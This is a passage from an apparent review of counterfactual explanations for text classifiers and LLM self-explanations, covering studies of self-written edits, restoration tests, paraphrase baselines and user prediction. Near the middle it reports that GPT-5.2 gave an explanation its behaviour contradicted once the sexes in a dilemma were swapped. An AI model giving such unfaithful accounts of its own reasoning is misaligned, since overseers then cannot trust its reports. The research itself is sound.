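*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas and colleagues, points the other way. They put ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, through the three-step test on film reviews and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Averaged over three prompts, these shares of labels changed:

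| Dataset | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| e-SNLI | Llama | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate 11.9 percentage points higher, according to a linear fit of flip rate against the logarithm of size that allowed for differences between datasets, model families and prompts. The rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87.

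The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of model sizes. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, the flip rate rose most steeply among small models. On film reviews with the basic prompt, Llama's rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Between Qwen's 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, the rate rose in three of six comparisons and fell in the other three. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, which is about where the gains level off.

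The studies also set different standards for an edit. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes but acknowledge that they couldn't check whether an edit was the smallest possible. With the basic prompt, the edits from their two largest models had an average distance of 12% to 23% of the text's length, so they could have been larger than needed to change the label. When the models in the table experiments were allowed to make larger edits than needed, they changed nearly every label too.

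Sentiment is also an easier target than an income threshold. A larger model can better identify which words make a review positive, and its own labels probably follow the same usage. It has no similar guide to the exact age at which it would start to predict an income above $50,000. Larger models seem better at making edits that change their own predictions, but there is little sign that they are better at keeping those edits minimal.

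The results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues fit this reading, although they write that smaller models tended to succeed more often. In their figures for the unrestricted prompt, the larger model of a family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in five. The smaller models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, within the range where Kalyvas and colleagues still found clear gains.

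An experiment could separate self-knowledge from shared word usage by having a model edit texts to change another model's label. If those edits worked as often as edits meant to change its own label, the flip rate would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

### Asking for the important words first

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits fell on the human rationales. Their score, evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP), is the share of edits inside the marked passages:

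$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{\text{edits inside the marked evidence}}{\text{all edits}}.$$

The review in their prompts reads "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". If annotators marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage", the seven-edit rewrite quoted earlier would score 5/7, or 0.71, because it changes all five marked words and also drops "the audience". An edit that replaces only "dull", "predictable" and "failed" would score 1, because every word it changes is marked.

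The score rose by about 3.2 percentage points with each doubling of model size. For the largest models it averaged between 0.50 and 0.59, so nearly half of their edits still fell outside the marked evidence. The score is hard to judge without knowing what share of the text annotators had marked, because edits at random positions would get a score roughly equal to that share.

The three prompts produced different kinds of edits. The basic prompt gave the model the text and the target label. The second kept the original classification in the conversation. The third followed FIZLE's guided form, with a list of important words before the edit. These are the results for the largest models on film reviews, where a closeness of 1 means an unchanged text:

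| Model | Prompt | Labels changed | Closeness | ESMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | basic | 82.4% | 0.883 | 0.439 |
| | with conversation | 96.0% | 0.860 | 0.477 |
| | words first | 89.4% | 0.916 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | basic | 94.0% | 0.780 | 0.543 |
| | with conversation | 84.9% | 0.868 | 0.613 |
| | words first | 82.9% | 0.887 | 0.598 |

Prompting the model to list the words first gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings and the highest ESMP also in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations less faithful, though they look more human and more minimal. They suggest that the edits reflect the structure of the prompt, which leads the model to search for words that resemble evidence.

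Their figures only partly support the loss of validity. The words-first prompt changed fewer labels than the conversation prompt in 13 of 20 settings, but more than the basic prompt in 11. For Qwen's three largest models, it changed fewer labels than the basic prompt on both datasets. Those models' edits also became smaller, which is a milder form of the trade-off in the tables.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had mixed results with a similar prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt cut validity on decisions such as loans from 90% to 47% and shrank the edits to about a third of their size. For Gemma 2 27B on sentence pairs, validity rose from 23% to 72% even though the edits became smaller, so a list of important words can evidently help a model that was editing the wrong ones.

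### Training models to predict themselves

Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models lack self-knowledge because ordinary training rewards them for predictions about text and the world, but never for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to supply the missing lessons. They worked with Tulu-2, an older model built on Llama 2, and limited each edit to one word. To build training examples, they redacted each word of a text in turn and found the one whose loss most reduced the probability of the model's own label. They then had a Tulu-2 model suggest a replacement that pointed to the next most likely label. With 13 billion parameters, the model's one-word edits changed these shares of its labels:

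| Dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 (short posts) | 30.3% | 59.5% |
| AG News | 4.9% | 41.7% |
| SNLI | 24.3% | 19.2% |

The one-word limit prevents the model from succeeding by rewriting the text. But when the model fails, it may be only because no single word would have changed the label. Researchers can't check this here as they can with a complete table. Even the constructed examples changed the label for only 43.5% of a sample of posts.

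Doi and colleagues also found that training on one kind of self-explanation improved others. For example, a model that had learned to list the words important to its decision also got better at replacing them. This suggests that it learned something about its own labels and not just a format. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks had little effect or made the explanations worse.

*Would this change your answer?* tests self-prediction more directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator to find odd behaviour in language models and test its causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether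 such an edit would change their behaviour. Training improved the models' answers substantially, including on new sources of prompts and on a kind of test left out of the training.

Their investigations included Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model much newer than any in the studies of self-written edits. The most recent models in those studies were o3 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025. But Karvonen and colleagues asked about edits the investigator had proposed, and counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points. Finding a minimal counterfactual requires finer predictions, because the model has to distinguish an edit that barely changes its label from one that falls just short. If training could make those predictions reliable, the six-step plan that barely helped DeepSeek-R1 might work.

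## Do the changed words show what drove the prediction?

Someone who sees "best" become "worst" and a positive label become negative may draw three conclusions:

1. The edit changes the label.
2. The label would not have changed without every part of the edit.
3. The original label depended on the words that the edit replaced.

Validity shows only that the edit changes the label. It doesn't show which of the generator's changes caused this and which were incidental.

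### Putting the original words back

Putting the original words back one at a time, which can shrink a self-written edit, also shows which changes were necessary. Polyjuice's version of the Polanski sentence changed two words, "best" to "worst" and "films" to "movies". The invented film classifier gives "movies" no weight, so the results are:

| Text | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| This is one of Polanski's worst movies | −1.1 | negative |
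| the same, with "films" restored | −1.0 | negative |
| the same, with "best" restored | 1.3 | positive |

Restoring "films" does not affect the label, so that change was unnecessary, but restoring "best" undoes the flip. The rewrite therefore reduces to the one-word edit that Growing Language found.

This test can mislead when either of two changes would have been enough to flip the label. Suppose "flops" has a weight of −1.5 and the rewrite is "This is one of Polanski's worst flops", which scores −2.6. Restoring only "best" gives −0.2, and restoring only "films" gives −1.0. The label stays negative both times, so it looks as if neither change matters, but undoing both brings the score back to 1.4.

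One solution is to keep each successful restoration before trying the next. If "best" goes back first, the text becomes "best flops", which is still negative. Restoring "films" as well would make it positive, so "flops" has to stay. If "films" goes back first, "worst" has to stay instead. Both edits are irreducible, and the order of restoration determines which one you get.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the same reasoning for tabular data. It calls a changed feature necessary if restoring it alone undoes the flip, and spurious if restoring it never matters. The remaining changed features matter only in combination.

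In the paper's toy example, a counterfactual changes five features, A to E. The label changes only if A changes together with either B or both C and D, and these two combinations are the irreducible edits. (The paper's formula has "and" and "or" the wrong way round for this reading.) A is necessary and E is spurious. Counting changed features would give all five equal credit, whereas the Shapley values are 7/12 for A, 3/12 for B, 1/12 each for C and D, and 0 for E.

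Unnecessary changes can badly distort a list of important features. Albini and colleagues ranked features by how often counterfactuals changed them in three loan and income datasets. They then removed the unnecessary changes from each counterfactual and ranked the features again. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 (almost no agreement) to 0.77.

*PAR* (2026), another method for tables, restores features one at a time, repeating until no more can be restored. For rewritten text, the test extends the irreducibility condition that SEDC uses for removals and is not an established method. It requires deciding which new words replaced which old ones, and a partly restored sentence may be unlike anything in the training data.

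### What the test costs

Restoring k changes one at a time takes k runs of the classifier, while testing every combination takes up to 2ᵏ. MiCE typically changed about 40 words in a film review, so checking them one at a time would take about 40 runs, and checking every combination could take about 1.1 trillion.

The cheap version is enough for a linear classifier if every change pushes the score towards the new label. If restoring any one word undoes the flip, restoring several words will undo it too. In other classifiers, changes can cancel out. Take a classifier that handles negation correctly and the following edit:

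- Original: "It is true that the plot is good."
- Edited: "It is false that the plot is not bad."

The edited sentence is negative about the plot. Changing only "good" to "bad" would also have produced a negative sentence, so the full edit is not irreducible. Restoring one word at a time doesn't reveal this, because undoing any one of the three changes makes the sentence positive again, so all three look necessary.

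Pope and Fern saw a related effect in CLOSS's edits, where some changes seemed to work only in combination with another. CLOSS ran the classifier about 420 to 560 times per text on average. Since it typically changed only one or two words, testing every combination of those changes afterwards would add very few runs.

### One decision can have several explanations

A prediction can have more than one irreducible edit. *ASTERYX* (2022) lists four for one prediction by a random forest with 16 yes-or-no features. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a three-class example in which changing one feature switches the prediction to the second class and changing a different feature switches it to the third. Similarly, one edit might turn a sports article into business news and another might turn it into world news. Both edits would help explain why the classifier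 chose "sports".

Whoever provides the explanation can therefore choose the one they prefer. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be easy to justify the choice afterwards with a reasonable-sounding rule for ranking explanations. The number of changes may not reveal the choice either. When the researchers allowed a method to change only non-sensitive features, its explanations could still change about as few features as before.

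If an irreducible edit leaves a word unchanged, that is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier ignored the word. Asking for several different edits helps, especially if some of them must keep the most obvious words.

### Separating the old word from the new one

Even when every change is necessary, a replacement both removes the old word and adds a new one. The invented film classifier gives these scores for the four combinations of "best" and "worst":

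| | "worst" absent | "worst" present |
|---|---|---|
| "best" present | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| "best" absent | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The label changes only when "best" is removed and "worst" is also added. The edit therefore shows that "best" supported the original decision, but not that the decision would have been different without it.

Changing "one" to "unwatchable" also passes the restoration test, because restoring "one" brings back the original label. But "one" contributed nothing to that label, so "unwatchable" causes the entire drop in the score.

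Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that a generator may change the label by exploiting the classifier's shortcuts. Such an edit can reveal a fault in the classifier, but not necessarily one that affected its prediction for the original text. A simple way to check whether the original word affected that prediction is to replace it with a neutral one.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, show that even this check leaves something out. They give each word two scores. Let c be a text similar to the original, y the original label and w the word in question:

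$$N(w) = P\big(f(c \text{ without } w) \neq y \mid c \text{ contains } w,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$S(w) = P\big(f(c \text{ with } w) = y \mid c \text{ lacks } w,\ f(c) \neq y\big)$$

Necessity, N, is the chance that replacing a word changes the label. Sufficiency, S, is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label produces the original label. For a good hate-speech classifier, "women" should be fairly necessary in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless.

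Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on posts labelled as hateful or abusive. They estimated the scores by masking words in hateful test sentences and filling the gaps with a version of GPT-2 trained on harmless text. One classifier gave these results:

| | "women" | "Muslims" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sufficiency | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Neutral or positive statements flagged as hateful | 2% | 78% |

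The two words have similar necessity scores, so counterfactuals that replace them would make the classifier seem to treat the two groups much the same. But their sufficiency scores differ. The word "Muslims" is often enough to get a text flagged, even in statements such as "I live with two Muslims". Finding this requires putting the word into other texts, because editing a single hateful post can't show it.

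### Would a harmless edit have done the same?

A label can also change because the classifier is sensitive to wording in general. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 medical exam questions about patients. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

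The size of a harmless edit also affects how many predictions change. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, while changing 60% altered 14%. They therefore compared each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text.

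They used this comparison to repeat an earlier study, which had found that language models are sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. They tested four kinds of edit on two Llama models, with three medical questions and five measures of change. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, and all 5 involved the smaller model and edits that added expressive words such as "really". Swapping or removing the patient's gender had no significant effect.

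The comparison can still detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. But with only 100 descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could easily have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the medical meaning, which would make real effects harder to detect.

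A factor can also influence a model without changing many labels. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently moved the model's score towards "nurse", by about 0.5 on a log-odds scale where scores typically varied by 15 to 20. Counterfactual tests that count only label changes will mostly miss an influence this small.

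Counterfactual methods need an even stricter comparison than these tests used, because Yang and colleagues decided in advance what to change, while a counterfactual method searches for an edit that changes the label. If each harmless edit had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, a search that tried 30 of them would succeed 79% of the time. In practice, texts near the decision boundary will flip often and others hardly ever. A fair test would run an equally long search on the same text, using only harmless edits of the same size. If that search also changes the label, the words in the original counterfactual may have no special influence on the prediction.

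### Changing one concept at a time

Another approach is to decide which concept to change and keep the rest of the text's content fixed. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, use a language model for this. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The service improves while the food and the decor stay the same. The estimated effect of the concept on classifier f is the difference between the two outputs, averaged over K edited versions if there are several:

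$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f(x'_i) - f(x)\big).$$

The label doesn't have to change, so this can also measure influences too weak to cause a flip.

Gat and colleagues tested the method on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had edited one concept at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. These human edits served as the reference. For 24 kinds of change and five models that predict star ratings, the researchers compared the effect of the human edit with the effect of the generated one. They also tried matching, which looks for an existing review with the desired difference instead of writing a new one. The average errors were:

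| Source of the edited review | One version | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits were clearly more accurate than matched reviews, which can differ from the original in many other ways. Averaging ten versions helped every method, probably because the accidental changes in each version partly cancelled out.

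The paper also defines a minimum standard called order-faithfulness, under which an explanation may rank one concept above another only if changing the first has a larger effect on the classifier. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, while methods that rely only on correlations can fail it. The proof requires the edited texts to produce the same predictions on average as correct edits would. It therefore supports the approach but does not guarantee that a particular generator keeps the other concepts fixed.

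The method needs a list of the relevant concepts and how they influence one another, which is easier to draw up for restaurant reviews than for a classifier whose shortcuts nobody knows yet. The method also explains predictions by concepts rather than individual words. The restaurant edit changed "but" to "and" as well as "rude" to "friendly", and only a further test, such as restoring "but", would show whether the conjunction mattered.

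### Do counterfactuals help a model name the important words?

If counterfactuals show what drove a decision, seeing one might help a language model list the words behind its own label. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* tested this on 100 reviews from each of three datasets, with LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o. The researchers compared three prompts:

- **Direct:** the model labels the review and lists the most important words.
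- **Parallel:** the model writes a counterfactual, then lists the words after seeing both texts.
- **Sequential:** the model lists the words, writes a counterfactual, then may revise its list.

If the counterfactual didn't change the label, the researchers used the direct prompt instead. To score a list, they masked its words and had the same model fill the gaps so as to reverse the sentiment. The score is the share of reviews whose label then changed. Some of the results were:

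| Model | Reviews | Words listed | Direct | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | products, one sentence | 1 | 82% | 82% | 74% |
| LLaMA3-70B | films, one sentence | 2 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| LLaMA3-70B | films, full length | 5 | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | products, one sentence | 1 | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | films, one sentence | 1 | 62% | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | films, full length | 5 | 68% | 70% | 69% |

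Across the 16 combinations of model, dataset and list length, the parallel prompt scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the direct one on average and never scored lower. The sequential prompt gained 1.3 points on average but scored lower than the direct one in four combinations. With 100 reviews per dataset, even the largest gains, of eight points, could be partly due to chance.

Like the "unwatchable" edit, the score also measures whether new words in those positions can change the label, not whether the old words supported it. If a model listed "one" for the Polanski sentence and then filled the gap with "unwatchable", "one" would count as important. The study didn't score randomly chosen words, so it's unclear how much of the 62% to 90% comes from choosing the right ones. Replacing any three words in an eleven-word product review may well be enough to reverse its sentiment.

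### Agreement with people is a different question

Researchers often check explanations against human rationales, the parts of a text that annotators marked as evidence. One measure, ESMP, is the share of edits that fall inside those parts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that prompting for important words first could raise ESMP without making the edits more likely to change the label. A high ESMP shows that the edits fall where people see evidence, but the classifier may have used something else.

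A second invented classifier shows how far apart the two can be. It has learned to like Polanski and ignores "best":

$$s = -0.3 + 0.8\,[\text{Polanski's}] - 1.2\,[\text{worst}].$$

The original sentence scores 0.5 and gets a positive label. Annotators would mark "best" as the evidence. Now compare three edits:

| Edit | Score | Label | Inside the human rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "best" becomes "worst" | −0.7 | negative | yes |
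| "best" becomes "early" | 0.5 | positive | yes |
| "Polanski's" becomes "Smith's" | −0.3 | negative | no |

Changing "best" to "worst" is valid, irreducible and in full agreement with the annotators, but the original decision did not depend on "best". Replacing "best" with the neutral word "early" shows this, because the label stays the same. Of the three edits, only changing the director's name reveals the reason for the positive label, yet it gets the lowest possible agreement score.

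Real classifiers have similar faults. In the classifiers that Balkır and colleagues tested, the word "Muslims" was often enough to produce a prediction of hate, but a person looking for evidence of hate would not mark it in "I live with two Muslims". A more accurate explanation of such a classifier will therefore agree less with human rationales.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts of this kind and tests them with edits that don't change the correct label. In one set of sentence pairs, contrasting extreme words, such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, predicted the label "contradiction" with a precision of 83%. One of the paper's edits removes this contrast but leaves a contradiction that a human annotator would still mark. A classifier that changes its label after such an edit was relying on the extreme words.

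## What do people learn from each kind, and which suits which task?

A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they measure this with two tests. In the forward test, people study explained examples, then predict the model's labels for other texts without explanations. In the counterfactual test, they see a text, the model's label and an explanation, then predict the label for an edited version. The result of each test is the change in people's accuracy from a first round without explanations.

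The design stops people from scoring well by guessing the correct label. The model was right on half of the texts, and half of the edits left its label unchanged. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

### A path of edits

One of the five methods tested, Decision Boundary, produces a counterfactual. It samples edited versions of a text and, from those that get a different label, picks the one with the fewest changed words. It then applies the changes one at a time, each time choosing the remaining edit that moves the score least. Readers see up to four steps, with the score at each. Delaunay and colleagues class the method as fully opaque, but the version tested swaps words in place, like an infilling method.

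Without explanations, people correctly predicted 62.7% of the labels for film-review sentences. The accuracy changes below combine both tests, and the ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Method | What readers see | Change in accuracy (points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | weights for five words | +1.0 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | words that usually guarantee the label | +1.7 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | a similar review and important words | +3.7 | 4.45 |
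| Decision Boundary | a path to a counterfactual | −1.9 | 3.85 |
| Composite | all four combined | +3.8 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The margin of error for Decision Boundary is about 13 points either way, so the method could help or harm noticeably. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly, so asking readers whether they like a counterfactual is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict.

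One test item shows why a valid counterfactual may not help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict the model's label for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The Decision Boundary counterfactual instead used "sappy", "link" and "unique", in partly different places. The model labelled both the counterfactual and the test sentence negative, but participants could not tell whether the two sets of changes mattered for the same reason. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants saw the explanations.

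### Edits that surprise people

Wu and colleagues studied what experienced users miss. Their 13 participants were graduate students familiar with explanation methods. The classifier decided whether two questions were duplicates. For each pair, the students saw the prediction and each word's SHAP score. They tried up to ten edits of their own, saw the results, and then predicted the label for six new edits.

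Two of the six were Polyjuice sentences that contradicted the SHAP scores. For example, changing "friend" to "woman" in a question about helping a friend with depression changed the label, although "friend" had a low score. The students got 45% of these predictions wrong, only slightly better than guessing.

This error rate is partly due to how the sentences were selected, because anyone who trusted the scores would tend to get them wrong. The study also didn't test whether seeing the answers helped the students with further texts. The study is better evidence that people explore too narrowly on their own, since 84% of the students' edits changed the highest-scoring words. One student saw the label change when "play with" replaced "help", and wrongly expected "find" to have the same effect.

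### More confidence than accuracy

Written explanations can make people feel they understand a model much better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

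On the same kind of test, language models gained more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from answering more often, because the models could leave questions unanswered. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so language models are an unreliable stand-in for human readers.

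The same caution applies to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who used five language models to predict how 18 models, some of them among the five, would answer 7,000 altered cases. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where A is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. The gain was between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men.

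These explanations were prose, not edited texts, but a second study tested something closer to a masking method's output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language model the most important word or sentence behind another model's answer about a passage. The language model then had to predict the answer to a different question about the same passage. Accuracy changed by −1.1 to +0.6 points with the word and rose by 9.9 to 16.9 points with the sentence. When a language model phrased the evidence more fluently, accuracy was only about 2 points higher than with no explanation.

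The evidence suggests that masked words are better shown in their original sentence than as a list, and that fluency alone shouldn't be expected to help. This evidence is indirect, because a word that mattered for one question may be irrelevant to the next.

### Masked and rewritten texts before the same readers

There appears to be no study that shows masked and rewritten counterfactuals to the same readers and compares what they learn. Several studies come close:

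- *CREST* had people rate two infilling methods and human edits for validity and naturalness. The human edits scored highest.
- Pope and Fern had eight people rank three substitution methods, but only on grammar.
- Wang and colleagues collected ratings of three prompting methods from three people.

None of these studies included masked texts or asked readers to predict labels.

Such a study would need to choose its test texts carefully, because texts made by deleting words would favour masking and texts made by substituting words would favour rewriting. In the invented film classifier, a reader can learn from the irreducible set "best" and "Polanski's" that removing "best" alone leaves the label positive. The edit from "best" to "worst" doesn't show this, but it does show the effect of putting in "worst".

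Without a direct comparison, the choice for each task has to rest on what the methods can detect and how well their edits work.

### Finding a spurious cue

Masking is a good first step when the suspected cue is already in the text, because it tests how the classifier responds to existing words. On a web page wrongly labelled as adult, masking identified "searches" and "airline". If the cue is usually absent, a generative or infilling method is needed to add it.

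Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to look for such a cue in a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One premise described a woman holding a baby by a window. The classifier decided that "This woman isn't looking out the window" contradicted the premise, but changed its label to neutral when "isn't" was replaced with "is not". The premise doesn't say where she is looking, so neutral is the right label for both versions.

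They then negated the second sentence in 895 pairs that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. Replacing a word such as "the" with "no" changed the label to contradiction in 92.8% of cases, compared with about 43% for adding "not". Some of the new labels may be correct, but counting them shows which pattern to investigate, which a single counterfactual could not do. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) describes a dashboard that also starts by diagnosing possible cues, then prompts a language model for more examples of them.

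Some cues, such as a confident tone, have no single word to mask, so testing them calls for a generative method. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studies reward models, which score the answers of language models. It uses a language model to add a suspected feature to an answer or remove it, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. This kind of test also needs a check that the rewrite didn't change other features.

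### Explaining a moderation decision to its author

Masking suits this task because it points to words the author wrote. Removing a post is also usually the non-default decision, so masking the evidence for it can change the label. A full rewrite would contain words the author never used and might not show which original words caused the problem.

Delaunay and colleagues warn that readers may find masked texts implausible and trust them less. A moderator can avoid this by showing the complete post with the decisive words highlighted. Replacing those words with neutral ones is a useful check before sending the explanation. If the classifier flags "I live with two Muslims" because of the word "Muslims", the explanation should show the post's author that fault rather than hide it behind a more reasonable-sounding rewrite.

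### Advising someone how to reword a text

A masked text doesn't show what to write instead, so advising writers on how to change a classifier's label requires an infilling method. But most counterfactuals make poor advice. For example, someone who loved a film will not want to replace "best" with "worst". The replacement words have to change the label while keeping the author's meaning.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its label, "genuine" or "fake", without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not make up a complaint about a rude receptionist.

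When people edited practice reviews to change a linear classifier's label, those who saw the word weights succeeded on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who didn't. In later tests without the weights, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%, though the first group still lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9. Most of the benefit therefore depended on seeing the weights while editing.

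For a BERT classifier, cue words from a linear model trained to imitate BERT improved people's later edits, but highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. A general list of cue words can explain a single decision poorly, as with the web pages, and still teach people habits that carry over to new texts. An adviser could combine such a list with meaning-preserving replacements and test each replacement on the classifier. The same advice would help someone disguise a fake review, so it may be unsuitable for a moderation system.

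### Tracing what in a prompt triggers an output

Masking parts of the prompt, as in prompt-counterfactual explanations, can narrow the search for the phrase responsible. Natural rewording is better for the final test because it can separate the effect of a phrase's meaning from the effect of its wording. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a language model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Masking the whole phrase could not have shown that the wording mattered more than the wish to be accepted.

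Their investigator runs 5 to 15 such experiments and samples 30 responses for each, so one case can take 450 responses. A case costs about $1 to $2 with a strong model as the investigator. Three tools that read the studied model's internal activations did not help another model predict which edits would change the behaviour.

### Producing training data

Generative and infilling methods suit the production of training data because a classifier needs complete texts to learn from. A masked text such as "This is one of MASK MASK MASK" has no clear sentiment. A person or a reliable classifier has to check the true label of each generated text.

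Early collections relied on human editors. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes how workers revised film reviews to fit the opposite label, keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that such rewrites can introduce new spurious cues, because editors tend to make similar changes.

Wu and colleagues had people label Polyjuice's sentences instead. For sentence pairs, this took about 36 seconds per usable example, compared with about two minutes to write one by hand. They added 1,574 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy on one outside test set was 57.7%, compared with 54.5% after adding the same number of ordinary examples. Accuracy on the original task was about the same (85.3% against 85.7%). Adding too many could lower accuracy, possibly by reducing the variety of the vocabulary.

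### Access, length and pairs of sentences

Practical limits may rule out the method that best fits the purpose. MiCE and CLOSS need gradients, which a company that offers a model only through an online service may not provide. Other methods need less access, but some run the model many times:

| Method | Needed from the explained model | Runs to find or check an edit |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | score | 1,395 for 15 words on a 100-word page |
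| Growing Net | label | 2,000 per round |
| CLOSS | gradients | about 420 to 560 |
| Polyjuice | label | one per candidate |
| iFlip, written feedback | label | at most six |

iFlip's low number makes it attractive when each query to the explained model costs money, though its generator is slow.

Methods that leave most words in place suit long texts better. In *CREST*'s tests on film reviews averaging 184 tokens, cfGAN's training failed, and Polyjuice's versions averaged only 95 tokens, about half the original length. Masking and infilling avoid this problem, though their searches take longer as the text grows.

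Sentence pairs need edits that can change several words together. Pham and colleagues show an example in which removing any one token seldom changed the prediction. Human editors also had to change more of the text in sentence pairs than in film reviews, and *CREST* reports edit distances of 0.42 and 0.14 respectively. A method that retries with larger edits, such as iFlip, is therefore a better choice for sentence pairs than one limited to single words. When a single word does change the label, as "no" often did, it is worth checking whether the relation between the sentences really changed or the classifier only reacted to the word.
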